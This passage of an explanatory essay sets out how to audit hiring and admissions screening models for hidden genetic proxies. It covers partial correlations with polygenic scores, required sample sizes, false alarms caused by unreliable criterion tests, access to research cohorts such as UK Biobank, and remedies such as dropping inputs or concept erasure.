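Legal scholars have tried to define proxy discrimination more precisely. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), a paper on EU law, distinguishes between a feature that could stand in for a protected trait and one that the algorithm actually uses that way. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could cap a variable's proxy power. For genetic information, a simple cap on correlation would work badly. In the 1958 cohort, a limit of 0.25 would rule out the essay model and even a perfect test of ability, but allow a photograph-based model that correlated 0.10 with a polygenic score.

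The contrary view is convincing when applicants have shown the ability that the job or course requires, as in an exam or a work sample. It is much weaker for faces, which the model uses only to guess at a skill. Guenzel and colleagues make the related objection that a firm screening by photograph could adjust its algorithm to select men and women, or Black and White applicants, at equal rates, but would still reject individuals within each group for features they can hardly change. An applicant who had worked hard to become more conscientious might look the same in the photograph.

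## How to audit a screening model for genetic proxies

Every good measure of ability correlates with polygenic scores, so an audit has to look for the correlation that remains among people of equal ability. This requires a research cohort with both DNA and the kinds of records the model uses. Nobody appears to have published such an audit of a working hiring or admissions model, but researchers have tested several steps of it on other problems.

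### The steps in order

1. List every input, including purchased data, and find out where it came from. Remove anything about the health of applicants or their relatives. This needs no DNA, and it deals with the most revealing information first. Essays and social media posts need a search too, because they may mention a relative's illness.

2. Name the criterion, which is the skill the job or course requires, and choose a test of it before seeing any results. An auditor who chose afterwards could pick whichever test made the problem disappear. Years of schooling is a poor criterion because it partly reflects the parents' money, so controlling for it could hide a model's preference for applicants from richer families.

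3. Run the model on the cohort's records and correlate its output with the members' polygenic scores for education. One score is enough to start with, since GWASs of schooling, income and occupational status find very similar genetic signals, as Abdellaoui and colleagues note.

4. Repeat the calculation while holding the criterion constant. The result is a partial correlation, which measures how closely the output and the polygenic score move together among people with the same test result.

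5. Drop groups of inputs in turn, such as addresses, photographs or essays. Retrain the model without each group and see how the partial correlation and the accuracy change.

6. Repeat the correlations separately in each ancestry group, because differences between groups' average scores can be artifacts.

The partial correlation is:

partial r = (r_ms − r_mc × r_sc) / √((1 − r_mc²)(1 − r_sc²))

Here r_ms is the correlation between the model's output and the polygenic score, r_mc is the correlation between the output and the criterion test, and r_sc is the correlation between the score and the test. If the test measures a skill perfectly and the model picks up only that skill, r_ms equals r_mc × r_sc and the partial correlation is zero.

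An audit that doesn't hold the criterion constant can pass a model that should fail. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether embeddings of chest X-rays reveal which patients have a chest tube. A hospital might share such embeddings so that others can detect collapsed lungs, and many patients with a collapsed lung have a tube. Even after a standard method for removing the tube information, an attacker could guess tube status with an AUC of 0.804 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Guessing from the diagnosis alone gives 0.886, so the embeddings seemed to disclose nothing extra. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker still reached 0.771.

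Dropping one group of inputs may change the results little even if that group contains a proxy, because other inputs often carry the same information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives this as the reason that deleting a protected attribute from a model doesn't work. An auditor should therefore also test each group of inputs on its own.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a check that doesn't require retraining the model. The auditor sets each suspect input to the same value for every candidate, scores the candidates again and records how each score changes. Employers can run this check on their own applicants because it needs no DNA. It shows how much a decision depends on an input such as address, but not whether that input is related to genes.

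### Inputs that reveal a lot about a few people

An average correlation can miss an input that reveals a lot about a few people, such as a résumé entry for an inherited-disease charity. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test for this problem in lending. The test divides people into bands by their value on one input and finds the band with the largest share of a protected group. In simulated data, 86 percent of the people in one band belonged to the group, although the input's overall correlation with membership was only 0.02.

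The test flags an input if that share reaches a threshold:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is the strength of evidence the auditor requires. For DNA, an auditor could define the group as the tenth of people with the highest polygenic scores, so π is 0.1. If B is 3, the threshold is 25 percent. In the Bristol study, 24 percent of the pupils in the top tenth for exam results were also in the top tenth for the education score, so exam results would only just pass. To choose B, Sharma suggests using inputs that reviewers have already accepted as reference points. For a school, exam results are an obvious one.

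### How many people an audit needs

An auditor usually wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a partial correlation r in a two-sided test at the 5 percent significance level. With one criterion held constant, the number of people required is about:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r))² + 4

Detecting a partial correlation of 0.10 takes about 780 people, 0.05 takes about 3,100, and 0.02 takes about 19,600. If a model with a partial correlation of 0.05 chose the top tenth from a pool of equally able applicants, those chosen would have an average polygenic score about 0.09 standard deviations above the pool's. In the essay model example, choosing for ability raised the average score by 0.51 standard deviations.

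The 1958 British cohort is only just large enough for this kind of audit. Wolfram's main comparison covered 3,399 people, but only 1,618 had complete data on every key variable. With the smaller group, an audit could reliably detect a partial correlation of about 0.07.

An audit that tests many polygenic scores needs a larger sample. If an auditor tried all 33 of Wolfram's scores at the 5 percent level, one or two would probably look significant by chance. A standard correction for this raises the sample needed to detect a partial correlation of 0.05 from 3,100 people to about 6,400, so it is better to choose one or two scores in advance.

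An audit needs a much larger sample to detect genetic proxies among people of African ancestry. Education and cognition scores explain, on average, only 12 percent as much variance among them as among Europeans, so correlations are about 0.35 (√0.12) times as large. A correlation of 0.05 among Europeans might therefore be only 0.017 among people of African ancestry. Detecting that would take about 26,000 people, so finding no correlation in a smaller sample is little evidence that there isn't one.

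Even among Europeans, noise in the score makes any correlation with it look weaker. Becker and colleagues treat a polygenic score as a noisy measure of the best prediction that common variants could give, and publish software that corrects for the noise. If a score explains 12 percent of the variance in schooling and a perfect one would explain 20 percent, the correlation between the two scores is √(12/20) ≈ 0.77. A measured correlation of 0.05 with the noisy score would then be about 0.065 with the perfect one.

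### A false alarm

A model that has learned only ability can still fail this audit, because no test measures ability perfectly. Suppose the model's output correlates 0.75 with true ability, the polygenic score correlates 0.39 with it, and the output and the score are related only through ability. The auditor controls for a test that measures ability with some random error and has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that two sittings would correlate 0.8. The output and the score would still have a partial correlation of about 0.08.

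1. The output and the polygenic score correlate 0.75 × 0.39 = 0.29.
2. The test correlates √0.8 = 0.89 with true ability. It therefore correlates 0.67 with the output and 0.35 with the polygenic score.
3. The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.2925 − 0.67 × 0.35 = 0.0585, and the denominator is 0.695.
4. The partial correlation is 0.08, although it should be zero.

With 3,100 people, this audit would wrongly flag the model more than 99 percent of the time. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for this situation in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, which shows that the error grows as the test becomes less reliable. The table uses the same two correlations with true ability.

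| Reliability of the criterion test | False partial correlation | Chance of wrongly flagging the model, with 3,100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | about 70% |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | over 99% |
| 0.68 | 0.13 | over 99% |
| 0.57 | 0.16 | over 99% |

The last two rows use the reliability of supervisors' ratings of job performance. *An updated meta analysis of the interrater reliability* (2024) found that two supervisors' ratings of the same person correlate at 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other staff. False partial correlations in hiring should be smaller than these rows suggest, because performance is harder to predict. If the model's output correlates at 0.42 with true performance and the polygenic score correlates at 0.12 with it, a reliability of 0.57 produces a false partial correlation of 0.02.

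In Wolfram's study, 0.75 and 0.39 are correlations with test results, not with true ability. If those tests had a reliability of 0.8, the correlations with true ability would be higher and the false alarm would be 0.12.

When a control variable is measured imperfectly, larger samples make a false alarm more likely. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. The partial correlation between the two was 0.33 when they controlled for people's ratings of the heat, and −0.02 when they controlled for the actual temperature. In another of their examples, with correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8 for both predictors, a sample of 30,000 people produced a false alarm 25 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

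An auditor can deal with this by calculating how unreliable the test would have to be for ability to explain the whole result. This break-even reliability is r_mc × r_sc / r_ms. If the essay model's output correlated 0.35 with the polygenic scores, the break-even reliability would be 0.75 × 0.39 / 0.35 = 0.84. If the ability test's known reliability were 0.84 or lower, the audit would have found no evidence of a proxy. If it were 0.95, some connection would remain unexplained. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the underlying ability from several tests or assume a stated reliability. These models also depend on assumptions, but ordinary regression makes a worse one, that the test is perfectly reliable.

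### Why an employer can't test its own applicants

The employer has access to the right people to study for the audit but is not allowed to collect their DNA, even for a good reason. The vendor may face a similar problem, since its customers can't lawfully send it applicants' genetic data. There are a few ways around this, but all have serious weaknesses.

Research cohorts already have the DNA. The UK Data Service provides the 1958 cohort's non-genetic data, and the essays are available separately. A committee at the Centre for Longitudinal Studies decides who can use the genetic data. Becker and colleagues' first release of ready-made polygenic scores covered 11 cohorts of 556 to 445,985 people, eight of them with more than 3,100. They split UK Biobank into three parts of about 149,000 people each. An auditor using UK Biobank should analyze only one part, because pooling them makes results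 look more certain than they are.

The main weakness of cohorts is their records, because a model that ranks résumés or video interviews can't run on survey answers. Members of the 1958 cohort did write essays, but at age eleven, so the essays could better test a method of reading essays than a particular hiring product. Cohort members also vary more than the applicants in most pools. An auditor can partly correct for this by picking members whose qualifications resemble the applicants'.

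Getting access to UK Biobank data is another obstacle. According to Yale's guide, *UK Biobank*, applicants need a record of health-related research, and their projects must benefit public health and must not cause discrimination. An audit meant to prevent discrimination might meet the last condition, but a hiring vendor would struggle to show a record of health-related research. In January 2025, UK Biobank decided to stop approving applications from insurance companies, so commercial users can't count on access. In April 2026, someone offered participants' data, without names, for sale on a Chinese marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) believes nobody bought any. It paused access and later accepted nine recommendations for better security, according to BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026).

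A trusted third party could avoid some of these problems. The institution that holds a cohort's data could run the model on its own computers and give the vendor only the correlations, so no DNA data would leave the institution. But the vendor would have to hand over a working copy of its model, which it may regard as a trade secret.

A university could also recruit volunteers to complete a real application and give DNA. Genotyping 3,100 people at $30 each would cost about $93,000, not including payment for their time. The volunteers should not be applying to the employer for a job, because the legal limits on testing applicants would then apply. Volunteers may differ from applicants, but they could submit the same kind of application, which no cohort includes.

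The cheapest alternative to collecting DNA is to use family background as a stand-in, for example by asking applicants about their parents' education. Lenders do something similar when they estimate race from surnames and addresses. Sharma warns that such estimates make real proxies look weaker than they are.

Parents' schooling is a weak stand-in for an applicant's polygenic score. A parent's score correlates about 0.35 with that parent's schooling, and a child's score correlates 0.5 with the parent's, so the child's score correlates only about 0.18 with one parent's schooling. (Similarity between partners would raise this somewhat.) If the model tracked parents' schooling only because it tracked applicants' DNA, a correlation of 0.05 between its output and the polygenic score would appear as a correlation of 0.009 with one parent's schooling. Detecting that would take about 100,000 applicants,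 and any effect of the parents' money on the application would obscure it. Family background can show whether a model favors applicants from privileged homes, which an employer should want to know anyway, but it is almost useless for detecting genetic proxies.

### What the remedies cost and leave behind

If an audit finds a partial correlation that an unreliable test can't explain, the simplest remedy is to drop the inputs responsible. Sharma tried this on a model that used California census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Sharma had flagged education as a proxy for one racial category, because at least 29 percent of people without a high school diploma belonged to it, compared with 12 percent of people overall. Removing education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887.

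Sharma proposes adjusting the input instead. A second model uses the other inputs to learn a correction for each person, which spreads the group's members more evenly across the bands. At the settings that noticeably reduced the proxy, the correction preserved 51 to 89 percent of the accuracy that education had added. The method works on one input at a time, so several inputs together could still reveal the group.

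Dropping an input makes little sense when the input is an essay and the proxy is somewhere in its embedding. Concept erasure methods instead remove one attribute from the embedding and try to keep everything else. The standard method finds the direction in the embedding that predicts the attribute and deletes that direction. It needs data on the attribute only once, to find the direction, so an institution with a genetic cohort could do that step and an employer could use the result without having DNA data.

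He and colleagues compared this standard method with their own version, which removes the tube information only among patients with the same diagnosis. The AUCs in the table's middle columns measure how well a model could still detect a collapsed lung.

| Embeddings | AUC for diagnosis, linear model | AUC for diagnosis, neural network | AUC for guessing tube status among patients with the same diagnosis |
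|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.870 |
| Tube information removed overall | 0.731 | 0.897 | 0.771 |
| Tube information removed within each diagnosis | 0.865 | 0.903 | 0.767 |

Removing the attribute overall mainly reduced the linear model's accuracy, and a neural network could still recover much of the information the method was meant to remove. The new version reduced accuracy far less and left about as much information about tube status. In tests on photographs of faces, the standard method left 92 to 97 percent of the information that the embeddings held beyond the permitted task. A third method, which subtracts the average difference between the groups, made tube status easier to guess among patients with the same diagnosis than it was in the original embeddings.

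The same problem would be worse for polygenic scores. If ability is the only connection between essays and DNA, the direction that predicts the polygenic score is the same one that predicts ability, and deleting it would leave a linear model with nothing to predict ability from. Deleting only the direction that predicts the polygenic score among people of equal ability should correctly remove nothing. But if the ability test is unreliable, essays will still seem to predict the polygenic score among people with equal test results. The method would then delete the whole ability direction, because it removes a direction completely however weak the connection is. Real embeddings don't fit this simple case exactly, so the loss would probably be smaller, but an auditor should rule out this kind of false alarm before erasing anything.

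Newer methods can also remove information that a neural network could detect. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested several methods on text, including short biographies where the aim was to hide each person's gender while still letting a model predict their occupation. The best earlier methods still let a classifier guess gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points better than chance. Their own method brought this down to about chance. The resulting loss of accuracy depended on the language model that produced the embeddings. It was mild with one of the newer models when the occupations were available during erasure. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a still better balance between erasure and accuracy on several datasets.

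These results may not carry over to polygenic scores. A person's gender is not part of the skill their occupation requires, so a method can in principle remove gender and keep skill. A polygenic score for education is connected to essays mainly through skill itself, so removing the score may remove information about skill too. Some methods, such as the one in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), work on categorical attributes, so an auditor would have to divide a continuous score into bands. Akbari and colleagues also found that erasure reduced accuracy more when the data were unbalanced, which is a reason not to fit it on a cohort that differs from the applicants.

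The most reliable remedy is to measure the skill directly, with an exam, a work sample or a job knowledge test, rather than inferring it from essays or photographs. This costs money and takes applicants' time, but it may well improve accuracy. The results will still correlate with polygenic scores. In the earlier example, a perfect measure of ability correlated with them more strongly than the essay model did. But a perfect measure would give people with higher polygenic scores no advantage over others of equal ability.
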